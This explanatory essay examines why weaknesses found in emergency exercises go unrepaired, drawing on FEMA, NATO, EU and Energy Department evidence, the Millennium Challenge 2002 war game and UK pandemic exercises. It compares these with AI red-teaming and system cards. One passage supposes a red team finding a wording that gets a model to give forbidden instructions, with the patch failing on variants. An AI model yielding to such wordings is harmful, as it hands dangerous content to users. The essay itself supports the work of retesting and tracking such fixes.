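# Why Findings from Exercises and Drills Go Unfixed, and What This Means for AI Safety Testing

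## What does it mean to observe a lesson without learning it?

Emergency services, armed forces and many industries hold exercises, which are simulated emergencies that test plans and people. Suppose a city's flood warnings go out two hours late in an exercise because only one senior official may approve them and that official is on leave. The evaluators may record this weakness, but the city has not repaired it until deputies have the power to approve warnings and the warnings go out on time in a later exercise with the official again away.

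The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2025) uses a similar case as an illustration, and real agencies have had the same problem. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) reviewed 91 after-action reports, which organisations write after an exercise or a real event. The reports, most of them from US state and local health departments, covered the 2009–10 influenza pandemic and three hurricanes. Forty-one of them contained a total of 116 statements about problems with public information and warning, and 12% of those statements concerned obstacles to releasing information in time. One agency had put its emergency messages through the same approval process as its routine ones.

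Practitioners commonly say a lesson was "observed, but not learned" when a weakness is recorded but not repaired. In *Why Do Lessons Learned Often Fail?*, Fry explains that this means the lesson was reported and no meaningful action followed. The problem matters for AI safety too, because AI developers test their systems and write up the faults, but these reports protect people only if someone acts on them.

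### The kinds of exercise

The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is a convenient model because it covers the whole cycle, from planning an exercise to tracking the repairs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. The programme appears to be current, because a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited public comment in June 2026 on collecting its documentation.

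FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which they act. The best known of the first group is the tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an emergency and the players discuss how they would handle a list of problems, in what FEMA calls a no-fault environment. Seminars, workshops and games also belong to this group.

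A drill is the smallest exercise in which people act. It checks one function, usually within one organisation, against a set standard. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* give practising evacuation procedures as an example. A functional exercise is larger and tests the staff who direct a response. Events unfold in real time, but the movement of crews and equipment is usually simulated. The functional exercise is FEMA's closest equivalent to a command-post exercise, in which a headquarters works through a crisis without sending anyone into the field. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send people and equipment to a site that may be large, with many activities going on at once.

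The format of an exercise affects which weaknesses it can reveal. In the flood example, officials at a tabletop might agree that the senior official approves warnings and move on to the next problem. A drill in sending warnings might begin after approval and so miss the delay. A functional exercise has a fair chance of catching the delay if the official really is out of reach. A full-scale exercise could also catch it and show whether residents' phones receive the message, but it costs far more to stage.

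The larger formats all need some events planned in advance. Controllers, who manage play, work from what FEMA calls a Master Scenario Events List, a timeline of expected player actions and of the "injects" (simulated calls, reports or news) that controllers will feed in. If a player does not do what the planners expected, a controller can add another inject to bring the exercise back to its objectives. Without such a list, a large exercise might never reach the functions it was supposed to test.

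### From the debrief to the improvement plan

Structured performance reviews owe much to the US Army, which developed its After Action Review in the 1970s (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006, *Lessons We Don't Learn*). Many emergency responders now use some version of it. Under the FEMA doctrine, the process starts as soon as the exercise ends, with a "hotwash", a short meeting where the players discuss what went well and badly. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief to compare their observations.

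The evaluators then compare what happened with what the plans called for. Where the two differ, they look for the root cause, the most basic reason an expected action did not occur. In the flood example, the late warning is a symptom. The warning was late because approval was missing, and approval was missing because the plan made no provision for the approver's absence. If the report identified only the symptom, the city might buy faster software for sending warnings, which would not reduce the delay.

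The findings go into a draft after-action report. Senior leaders of the participating organisations review the draft, and the organisations then hold an after-action meeting to agree on the findings, the corrective actions (specific changes meant to remove each weakness), and who will carry them out and by when. The improvement plan lists these actions. FEMA wants each one to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, a requirement it added in 2020, according to its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision Information Sheet* (2020).

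A corrective action can meet those five criteria without fixing the weakness. FEMA's model corrective action is for an invented Central City, where several organisations are confused about their roles when hazardous materials spill. The city will hold a seminar to clear up the confusion, with one deadline for planning the seminar and another for listing the people to invite. The city could meet both deadlines, and an official could then mark the action as done, without any responder becoming less confused. This formal marking, called closure, is evidence that a task is finished, but not necessarily that the weakness is gone.

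The blank form that goes with the doctrine, FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), has a similar gap. Its improvement plan has columns for the weakness, the corrective action, the responsible organisation, a contact, a start date and a completion date, but none for funding or for a retest of the same weakness. The doctrine asks organisations to track corrective actions until completion and to have a system for validating those they have carried out, but it leaves the procedures to them. An organisation that simply fills in the form can stop at the completion date.

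### Lessons identified and lessons learned

Military and civil planners distinguish between lessons identified and lessons learned. A lesson identified, also called a lesson observed, is a finding that has been recorded but has not yet changed anything. A lesson learned is a finding that has led to a change which later proved to work. Donahue and Tuohy thought "lessons learned" was often a misnomer, because organisations use it for lessons they have only identified.

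Official definitions vary in how much they require. NATO (2022) counts a lesson as learned only once the people it affects work differently. Under this definition, even an excellent report on a logistics fault is not a lesson learned until the logisticians change what they do. The UK government goes further and requires an organisation to complete a planned change and evaluate it as successful. It adds another stage, "embedded" learning, for changes that have become routine and keep working in later exercises and real emergencies.

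The number of lessons counted as learned depends on these definitions. NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report* (2017), by the International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN), examined five major exercises. Commands had identified 142 lessons, of which the formal process had recognised 3 as learned. Under NATO's rules, that recognition requires an overseeing authority to validate the remedy. The commands had made some changes to policies and plans in response to exercises, so the figure of 3 counts only validated remedies and probably understates the improvements. A remedy that hasn't been validated may still work, but nobody can be sure of that before the next emergency.

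### The chain from finding to repair

Put together, the doctrine and the definitions describe a chain of seven links. A weakness has to get through all of them.

1. The exercise exposes it. If the official who approves flood warnings happens to be at her desk that day, the warnings go out promptly and the gap in the plan stays hidden.
2. Someone records it accurately. A report that "communication could be improved" has lost the cause.
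3. The record reaches a person who can act. The press officer who noticed the delay probably cannot rewrite the rules on approval.
4. It gets an owner and money. An owner is a named person or body with the duty, the authority and the budget to carry out the corrective action. The UK guidance warns that the organisation which identified a lesson may not be the one that has to act on it.
5. The owner makes the change.
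6. A retest confirms that the change works.
7. The change outlasts staff turnover. The UK guidance cautions that people can slip back into old ways, and that learning erodes, unless an organisation keeps working at it.

The four main causes of unfixed findings act at different points. Scripting, which fixes an exercise's events or outcome in advance so that players cannot take it off course, stops the exercise from exposing weaknesses. Fear of embarrassment leads people to distort the record or keep it from those who could act on it. When nobody is responsible for fixing a finding, it gets no money and the change never starts. Ritual drills, which people hold because they are due and whose results change nothing, don't retest earlier repairs, so those repairs decay unnoticed.

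A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a chain like this can lose even when no link looks disastrous. Suppose an exercise exposes 40 weaknesses.

| Step | Share that survives the step | Weaknesses left |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise exposes the weakness | (starting point) | 40 |
| Evaluators record it | 80% | 32 |
| It gets an owner | 60% | 19.2 |
| The owner gets money | 50% | 9.6 |
| The change passes a retest | 70% | 6.7 |

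About 7 of the 40 weaknesses, or 17%, end as confirmed repairs. The arithmetic is 40 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, which assumes that each rate applies only to the weaknesses that passed the step before. The 70% is a share of the funded weaknesses. If it were a share of all 40, the city would have 28 repairs instead of 7. For the same reason, multiplying an ownership rate from one study by a funding rate from another would be a mistake unless each study counted only the weaknesses that passed the previous step.

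The same calculation indicates which step is most worth improving. Raising a step's rate to 100% divides the final result by the old rate. Perfect recording would lift the outcome from 6.7 repairs to 8.4, while funding repairs for every weakness that has an owner would double it to 13.4. Whatever the rates, the largest gain comes from raising the lowest one to 100%. An organisation that responds to each disappointing exercise by writing better reports may be improving the step with the least to gain.

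The calculation can overstate the city's success because it includes only the weaknesses the exercise exposed and stops at the retest, before staff turnover has had time to undo any repairs. But it also gives every weakness equal weight, which can understate what the city achieved. The UK guidance advises organisations to score each lesson by how likely the problem is to recur and how much harm it would do, and allows them to take no action on some if they record why. If the 7 repairs dealt with the most dangerous faults and the other 33 were trivial, the city did fairly well. A low repair rate is a reason to check what was left undone and whether anyone decided to leave it.

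### The vocabulary of AI testing

AI developers have their own versions of these instruments. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it stays within the permissions its users have given it. A red team is a group of people who attack or challenge a system to expose its weaknesses. The term comes from military practice, and red teams also test plans and organisations. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and risks, and it serves some of the same purposes as an after-action report. The closest equivalent to an improvement plan is a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which test results call for which safeguards. But the developer writes the framework before it has the test results, while an improvement plan follows the exercise.

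The comparison with drills has limits, because a drill tests a group of people and their procedures, while an AI evaluation tests a model as well as the organisation around it. Somebody in that organisation has to notice a bad result, pass it on and perhaps hold back a release. The fix may therefore be further training of the model, monitoring of its use, or a change to the company's rules on who can stop a launch. Replacing a model also resembles staff turnover, since a fix that worked on the old model may not carry over to the new one, and the only way to find out is to retest the new model.

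The other difference is that developers often test their own models. Emergency agencies also assess themselves, and under the FEMA doctrine the lead evaluator is a full member of the team that plans the exercise. But a fire service has no product launch that depends on how a drill goes. A developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a launch, and unless outsiders have also tested the model, the developer largely controls what anyone else learns about the fault.

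## How often do findings go unfixed?

There is no general rate for how often findings go unfixed. Researchers have counted related things, such as how many exercise reports name someone to act on each recommendation, and how many problems recur in a later exercise or disaster. Most of these counts come from public health and from US nuclear sites. They suggest that unfixed findings are common there, but it is much harder to say how common.

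### European health exercises before COVID-19

The most detailed count comes from *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* (Utheim, Gawad and colleagues, 2023), a Norwegian Institute of Public Health study of all 19 reports in a European Commission database of health exercises and reviews. Seventeen reports, dating from 2005 to 2018, described simulation exercises, with scenarios ranging from a smallpox outbreak to an acid leak on a ferry. The other two described reviews the Commission held during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The reports contained 357 recommendations in total, with between 5 and 55 in each. One researcher sorted the recommendations by subject, a second checked the sorting, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

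Only 6 of the 19 reports named the organisation responsible for following up each recommendation. None of the exercise reports contained an action plan or led to one, and the teams that ran the exercises had no authority to draw one up. Utheim and colleagues could often work out whom a recommendation was meant for. They assigned 211 to EU agencies, 64 to countries and 57 to both, leaving 25 with no clear addressee. Thirty-three of the recommendations called for clearer roles and responsibilities, mostly for EU bodies.

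The researchers then looked for earlier recommendations that resembled ten early lessons the Commission had drawn from COVID-19 in 2021, and found them for eight of the ten. The closest match was on disease surveillance. In 2005, an exercise called Common Ground led to a recommendation for an online system where countries could enter data in real time during a crisis. Similar recommendations followed exercises in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the Commission concluded that Europe needed stronger surveillance and more complete data.

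Europe did act on some of the advice. The EU's disease agency, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), published a guide to revising national pandemic plans that drew on the experience of 2009. The EU also set up an authority in 2021 to secure vaccines and other medical supplies in a crisis. Utheim and colleagues believe that the pandemic triggered or sped up many of these changes. Their study is good evidence that the arrangements for follow-up were poor. But they worked mainly from the exercise reports and did not count how many of the 357 recommendations had been carried out.

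### Missing reports and recurring problems

Staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) attempted a global review but could not obtain many of the reports. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) states that the WHO supported 63 reviews of real events and 117 exercises between February 2016 and December 2019. Staff could obtain reports for only 42 of the reviews and 56 of the exercises, or 54% of the total. Countries hold these reviews and exercises voluntarily, and Copper and colleagues suspect that some withhold reports on sensitive subjects, such as chemical or nuclear events. A country with no available report may still have fixed everything it found, but outsiders cannot check.

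The reports that did exist were often late. The WHO advises countries to review an emergency within three months of its end. Among the 23 reviews with usable dates, the median delay was 125 days and the longest was 399, by which time people may have forgotten details that would have explained what went wrong. Some recommendations were for a definite task, such as improving the isolation of patients, while others were for training or better plans in general terms. Copper and colleagues describe putting recommendations into practice as a persistent challenge, but they had no data to measure it.

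The US study by Savoia and colleagues shows which problems agencies report most. Thirty-two of the agencies' after-action reports contained 179 statements about difficulties in running an emergency operations centre, the room from which officials direct a response. Confusion over roles accounted for 23% of the statements. Another 17% concerned poor use of the Incident Command System, the standard American scheme for deciding who is in charge. Both problems were among the most common in reports on the influenza pandemic and in those on hurricanes. However, the researchers pooled the reports and did not follow any one agency over time, so their figures cannot distinguish ten health departments that each had a problem once from one department that had it ten times.

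Donahue and Tuohy read government reports on large US incidents over two decades and found command problems after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. They also brought together eleven experienced incident managers, most of them chiefs, and asked "what problems do you see on every incident?" Several immediately named unclear and conflicting command structures, and everyone else nodded.

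This is useful testimony from people who had managed some of the worst American disasters of the period, but it is weak evidence of how often findings go unfixed. The question assumed that some problems occur every time, and by the paper's own description, the reading of the reports was informal and used no coding scheme. The study also excluded reports on exercises, so it covers lessons from real incidents only. The four disasters struck different places and involved many different agencies, so New Orleans in 2005 could have had its command problems even if Oklahoma City had fixed its own.

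### Nuclear sites that inspectors revisit

An independent office in the US Department of Energy sends assessors to a few of the department's sites each year, including nuclear weapons plants. They watch emergency exercises and look at what each site did about earlier findings. The office then publishes the weaknesses that several sites shared. The department's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Emergency Management Programs* (2018) covers four sites that the assessors examined in 2017. A 2019 report with the same title covers three sites, and a 2020 report covers four.

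The assessors' reports list similar weaknesses. In 2017 they found that response teams communicated poorly, that exercises left some emergency capabilities untested, and that some corrective actions had not fixed the original problem. They noted that their 2015 and 2016 reports had listed similar faults. A year later they wrote that they had raised similar concerns about communication in each of their last four reports. In one exercise that year, responders to two neighbouring chemical releases failed to coordinate and put a command post in a potentially hazardous area. In 2020 the assessors again listed communication as a weakness, along with exercises too simple to test the responders fully.

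These reports mostly show weaknesses recurring across the department, rather than individual sites failing to fix their own. The three reports cover ten sites, and only Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, appears twice, so a fault listed in two years usually belonged to two different sites. The second site could have learned from the first, but in 2020 the assessors suspected that some sites were not checking whether published lessons applied to them.

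The 2018 assessments are more informative because the assessors traced particular findings. At one site, several weaknesses in that year's exercise resembled findings from an earlier full-scale exercise. Another site had not fully dealt with two findings. Its managers had wrongly judged one insignificant, so they had not investigated its causes in depth. They had closed the other although their corrective actions left part of the problem unfixed, and their plan included no check on whether those actions worked.

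Pantex did better. Independent reviewers verified its completed corrective actions and, where appropriate, tested them in practice, which revealed further improvements to make. The plant was already changing its emergency programme in response to a 2015 recommendation from a federal safety board. But the assessors listed no full-scale exercise at Pantex in 2018, so they had stronger evidence that its process was sound than that its emergency response had improved.

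The U.S. Department of Energy does not report how many findings its assessors traced or what share of them sites had resolved. The assessors judged the programmes they visited to be generally well developed, and saw some improvement in how every site they visited in 2018 handled its findings. The reports show only that some findings stay open and others are closed too early, even at nuclear sites, where rules require corrective actions and inspectors come back to check.

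### Europe in 2026

The EU has rebuilt much of its health-security system since the pandemic. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues, October 2026) surveys the public evidence that the new arrangements work. The researchers gathered 35 official sources from January 2024 to mid-September 2026 and extracted 190 observations, nearly all about a specific capability such as laboratory testing or medical evacuation. One source summarised assessments of countries that also had their own reports, so they left it out of their totals to avoid double counting. That left 34 sources and 175 observations.

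Twenty-nine of the 34 sources contained a policy commitment, but only 8 recorded a completed exercise. In 62 of the 175 observations (35%), the source itself acknowledged a gap. For example, some databases could not exchange information, and countries did not always turn lessons from exercises and emergencies into formal corrective actions. Lithuania often took part in exercises, yet the ECDC advised it to adopt a systematic way of working the lessons into its national plans. It had, however, made some changes after earlier events and exercises, including digital procedures and a system for activating its emergency centres in stages.

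Some of the gaps behind the 35% may be new discoveries, and governments may be working on others, so the figure is not the share of findings that Europe has failed to fix. The percentage also depends on who wrote the documents. The ECDC's country assessments, which are meant to record strengths and shortcomings, acknowledged gaps in 55 of 100 observations, compared with 7 of 75 for the other documents, many of them strategies and work programmes. Leaving out Cyprus alone lowers the overall figure to 30%.

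One researcher did all the original coding, and nobody else checked it independently. Goniewicz and colleagues also warn that a lack of public evidence does not prove that a capability is missing, since governments may test things without publishing the results. Their survey therefore shows that, six years after COVID-19 reached Europe, the public can read far more about what governments plan to do in a health emergency than about whether they have tried it, but it does not show that governments failed to learn.

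### Why nobody has a general rate

A researcher would have trouble getting either of the numbers needed to calculate the share of findings that are fixed. The first is the total number of findings from a given year, and the second is how many of those weaknesses were gone some years later.

Many recommendations are too vague to score. One agency in the sample of Savoia and colleagues resolved to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not say what the plan would include, so scorers could disagree about whether a given document qualifies. Suppose an agency has 100 recommendations, only 40 of them precise enough to score, and has carried out 20 of those 40. Its rate on the precise ones is 50%, but its rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 20%, if it did nothing about the other 60, to 80%, if it acted on all of them. Researchers who report only the 50% would be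 assuming that agencies carry out vague recommendations as often as precise ones.

Closures are easier to count because many organisations already track them. But one Department of Energy site closed a finding too early, and a count of closures would treat that as a success. Such a count can also miss repairs, for example if an agency fixes a weakness during a routine update of its plans and never records the fix against the original finding.

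Recurrence in later exercises seems to be a more independent sign that a weakness went unfixed, but reviewers can mistake a new weakness for an old one because they group weaknesses under broad labels. Savoia and colleagues found trouble in communicating with outside partners during both the influenza pandemic and the hurricanes. In the pandemic, health departments mainly struggled to establish contact with new partners such as schools and private companies. In the hurricanes, agencies often used terms inconsistently and misunderstood each other's messages. An agency could have agreed on common terms after a hurricane and still not known whom to call at the schools when influenza arrived. A reviewer would then record a recurring communication problem, even though the agency had fixed the first problem and the second was new.

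A fault may also return because its repair did not last. In 2019 and 2020, Department of Energy assessors saw weaknesses in responders' skills that they had not observed in previous years. They pointed out that sites were losing experienced staff and that newer responders might not be getting enough practice. A site that had trained its responders well five years earlier but had since lost most of them would need a different remedy from a site that had never trained its responders. A count of recurring problems would not distinguish between the two.

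The share of findings counted as unfixed also depends on how long after the exercise it is measured. A finding from last month's exercise may still be unfixed without anyone having neglected it. The unfixed rate will normally be higher after one year than after five, unless fixes lapse faster than organisations make them. Two studies that wait different lengths of time could therefore report very different rates for equally diligent agencies.

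### The problem of hindsight

A sceptic can reasonably say that cases that draw attention because a disaster followed make organisations look worse than they are. Investigators have much less reason to search for warnings that people heeded than for ones they ignored, because a fault repaired in time causes no disaster to investigate. The 22 lessons of Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise of 2016, became famous because COVID-19 followed, and US Navy investigators studied the fire drills aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard because the ship burned in 2020.

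The finding that 8 of 10 COVID-19 lessons had come up before does not show how often agencies fix the problems found in exercises, because it is a share of the pandemic's problems rather than of the exercises' findings. Suppose exercises produced 100 findings and agencies fixed 90 of them. A pandemic then exposes ten problems, eight of which are among the ten unfixed findings. Exercises would have given warning of 8 of the 10 problems, even though agencies had fixed 90% of the findings. If agencies had fixed only 10 of the 100, the figure could still have been 8 out of 10.

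Broad wording adds to the difficulty. One of the Commission's ten lessons was that preparedness needs constant investment, scrutiny and review. Utheim and colleagues matched it to four earlier exercises, but 357 recommendations were likely to include something similar. The match on surveillance is more persuasive because the 2005 recommendation was specific.

Studies of recurring problems also tend to miss successful repairs, because there is no reason to repeat a lesson in later reports once people have learned it. For example, the incident managers whom Donahue and Tuohy consulted said that within eighteen months of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, every police tactical team in the United States had changed its procedure for dealing with an active shooter. The study includes this change only because the managers remembered it, and nobody in the study checked their recollection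 against police records.

The objection is weakest for evidence from people who examined findings without waiting for a disaster. Measuring a repair rate also requires following the same findings over time.

| Evidence | Does the result depend on a disaster? | Did anyone follow individual findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Utheim and colleagues, on owners and action plans | No | No |
| Utheim and colleagues, on COVID-19 lessons | Yes | No |
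| Copper and colleagues | Partly, since some reports covered real events | No |
| Savoia and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Donahue and Tuohy | Yes | No |
| U.S. Department of Energy | No | Yes, for some findings |
| Goniewicz and colleagues | No | No |
| NATO's audit of five exercises | No | Yes |

Only the evidence from the Department of Energy and NATO does well in both columns, and neither source is ideal. The department's assessors choose sites by risk, and in 2017 they picked ones whose programmes had recently changed, so they may have found more problems than a random sample would have shown. NATO's auditors counted only validated fixes, so they probably missed some others. The COVID-19 objection also doesn't apply to the missing owners and action plans in the European reports, because they were already missing before the pandemic.

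The sceptic is therefore right about the most dramatic statistic, but the problem is real. Even organisations that had not had a disaster left recommendations without an owner and closed findings without checking the repair. The remaining evidence is not enough to give a reliable percentage of findings that go unfixed.

### What a count for AI would need

None of these studies covers the testing of AI systems. Goniewicz and colleagues recorded how their sources treated AI, but only as a tool for health agencies or a threat to them. Applying the European or nuclear figures to AI developers would be guesswork.

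A comparable count for AI red teams would give the total number of weaknesses a team found in a given period, the number the developer fixed, and the number of fixes that passed a retest. It would also have to include the weaknesses the developer decided not to fix, with its reasons, because otherwise a developer could improve its rate by leaving out the hard cases. A system card that describes the red team's attacks and adds that the developer has "addressed" them would not be enough, because readers could not tell how many weaknesses remained or whether anyone had retried the attacks.

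The measurement problems would also arise in AI safety testing. Suppose a red team finds a wording that gets a model to give forbidden instructions. The developer trains the model to refuse that wording and closes the finding, but a slightly different wording still works. Whether this counts as an unfixed fault or a new one depends on how broadly the red team described the original. Testers could settle this before the retest by stating what range of wordings the fix has to withstand.

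AI developers can retest more easily than emergency services can. A health department can't stage a pandemic exercise every week, but a developer can save many of its red team's attacks and rerun them on each new model at little cost. For those attacks, at least, the expense of retesting would be a poor reason not to publish the number of unfixed findings.

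## How does scripting hide the weaknesses that matter?

In a scripted exercise, planners write a timed list of events, a control team releases the events and decides what the players' actions achieve, and play ends at a point the planners chose beforehand. FEMA's Master Scenario Events List is a mild form of scripting. In the strictest form, the planners also decide beforehand who will win.

A scripted exercise can miss a weakness because the planners leave out the event that would expose it. For example, a flood scenario that keeps a senior official at her desk doesn't test how the response would work without her.

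Controllers may also overrule the players. Suppose the official is away and the duty officer, correctly following the plan, refuses to send warnings without her approval. The timetable has an evacuation starting at noon, so a controller announces that the warnings have gone out. The city practises its evacuation, but the record omits the delay unless an evaluator writes down why the controller stepped in.

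Or the players may know too much about what is coming. If everyone knows the exercise starts at ten on Tuesday, the official will probably keep her phone on that morning, and the warnings will go out faster than they would in a real flood.

All of this happened in an American military exercise in the summer of 2002. The exercise is unusually well documented because the commander of the opposing side and the generals in charge both described it in detail.

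### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress had told the US armed forces to test how they would fight future wars. In response, they ran Millennium Challenge, which combined live troops with computer simulation for about three weeks in July and August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that it cost $250 million.

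Joint Forces Command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations, which was supposed to shorten a campaign from months to weeks. The concept included "operational net assessment", a method of pooling intelligence so that commanders could predict how an enemy would react. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted a US force, Blue, against Red, a rogue commander in a Gulf state that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played the Red commander. On the eve of the exercise, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said that it was free play and that Red could win.

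Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) explains why he attacked first. Blue had moved major forces into the Gulf and sent Red eight demands with a deadline, and his two attempts to open talks had failed. He concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio.

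Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while sending speedboats packed with explosives toward the fleet. By Zenko's account, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper remembered it lasting ten minutes at most. Kernan had real troops waiting at bases across the United States to practise a landing, which could not go ahead without a fleet, so he told the control team to refloat the ships.

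According to Van Riper's report, the control team set Blue's losses by working out the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage ship by ship, but the controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

The control team also restricted Red in other ways, some of them before the attack. Van Riper recorded these restrictions and the reasons the controllers gave.

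| When | What Red wanted to do | What the controllers decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Lay mines and attack ships as Blue's forces arrived | Refused | Blue could not change its orders before play began |
| From the start | Begin attacks at night | Refused | Too few staff to run Blue's side around the clock |
| 27 July | Have terrorists shoot down a civilian aircraft supporting Blue | Refused | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not be interrupted |
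| 29 July | Use nerve agent if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused | It did not fit the Red commander's character |
| 5 August | Defend four islands | Red's forces on two of them had to surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |

From 29 July the exercise director instructed Van Riper's chief of staff directly. Messages quoted in the report told Red's air-defence units to turn on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If any radars survived, the controllers would switch them off. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

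Two later episodes involved operational net assessment. From 1 August, Blue's simulated intelligence systems could not find the Red commander. This failure was useful evidence about the method, but the controllers responded by scripting his location each day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August. Blue's commander also praised the method for enabling a raid on a terrorist group. Van Riper reports that the information for the raid had come from members of the control team, who afterwards worked backwards to connect it to the intelligence database. Anyone who read only the results would have credited the method with both successes.

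Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise. He rated how much each restriction affected the assessment, and called several of them minor, including the one-sided simulated news coverage. He was a partisan witness and could see only Red's side. For example, he complained that Blue had hardly tried to influence Red's population, but control staff later told him that Blue had run many such operations and that the material had never reached his team.

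### The organisers' defence

Kernan replied at a Pentagon press briefing on 17 September with Major General Dean Cash, who had directed the experiment. Their main argument, in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. The command had 11 major concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives to examine, and it had borrowed troops and aircraft that the armed forces needed for real operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The large transport planes, for instance, were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said that in a war he would wait for a chemical attack to clear or land somewhere else. In the experiment he could do neither, so he barred the attack.

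He also thought the simulation had treated the fleet unfairly. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions. The Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these had been firing on civilian traffic.

These are serious objections to reading the sinking as a forecast of a real battle. Van Riper's report partly answers one of them. After learning that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down Red's air-launched missiles, the retired naval officer discounted every hit from an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But he did not redo the calculation with the fleet back over the horizon, so nobody knows how many ships Red would have sunk there.

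The timetable also gave Red an advantage. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to make certain moves. A real enemy would seldom know this so precisely, and knowing it may have made some of Red's plans look better than they were.

Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But his own command's final report, which Zenko quotes, later stated that Red's freedom had been "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. The official record therefore supports Van Riper's claim that the ending was scripted, but it does not show that the organisers scripted it to make their ideas look good. Time pressure would explain most of the restrictions. Kernan also told reporters in the same briefing that operational net assessment still lacked the tools it needed, which a command set on proving the method would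 probably not have admitted.

The organisers still learned part of the lesson of the sinking. Cash said that the staff's intelligence method had failed to warn them of Red's attack, although Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had sensed that it was coming. Bell called the defeat a disaster from which everyone had learned, and estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

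People outside the exercise learned less. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the final report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), Van Riper's own report stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after Jones had asked for it.

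Refloating the ships was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting and the first result was already known. The damage came afterwards, when the controllers decided the outcome of later fights and the command still counted the exercise as an assessment of its concepts. Kernan pointed to a better arrangement, a simulation without live troops, which can be stopped, reset and rerun until the data are good enough. The command could have let Red play freely in such a simulation and used the live landing purely as training.

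### Emergencies that nobody rehearsed

Van Riper could at least say what the controllers had stopped him from doing. But when planners leave an emergency out of the scenario, nobody has to overrule a player, so the omission is much harder to notice.

Britain's pandemic preparations had an omission of this sort. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that no exercise in any of the four nations had simulated a new infectious disease spreading on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Yet the inquiry's timeline of the most important exercises lists 13 between 2003 and 2018.

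The two best known took place in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, concerned an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The participants discussed quarantine at some length. Exercise Cygnus, in October, simulated an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. But it opened in the seventh week of the pandemic, so the more than 950 participants had no chance to try to stop the virus from spreading.

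Alice was about containing a disease, and Cygnus was about coping with enormous numbers of patients. COVID-19 required the UK to do both at once. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or at Public Health England, the national public health agency, had looked at the two exercises together and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

A scenario with thousands of cases in the early weeks might have revealed how small the existing system for testing and contact tracing was. The former head of Public Health England told the inquiry that, for diseases like MERS, the agency used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. It had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing itself. Such an exercise could have led someone to ask who would process the tests, although it could not have built the missing laboratories.

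The planners had reason to rehearse containment, even though it would be unfair to blame them for failing to foresee COVID-19 itself. In 2003 an exercise in Northern Ireland called Goliath had already identified a need for more discussion of how to prevent a virus's initial spread. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency's review of the SARS epidemic concluded that contact tracing and quarantine had worked abroad even without a vaccine or a rapid test. The planners are harder to fault for leaving out lockdowns, since Hallett describes the March 2020 order to stay at home as previously unimaginable.

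The exercises also left out people who would have known about other problems. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships of local services that handle emergencies, took part in Cygnus. For the inquiry, two experts on health inequality examined documents from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

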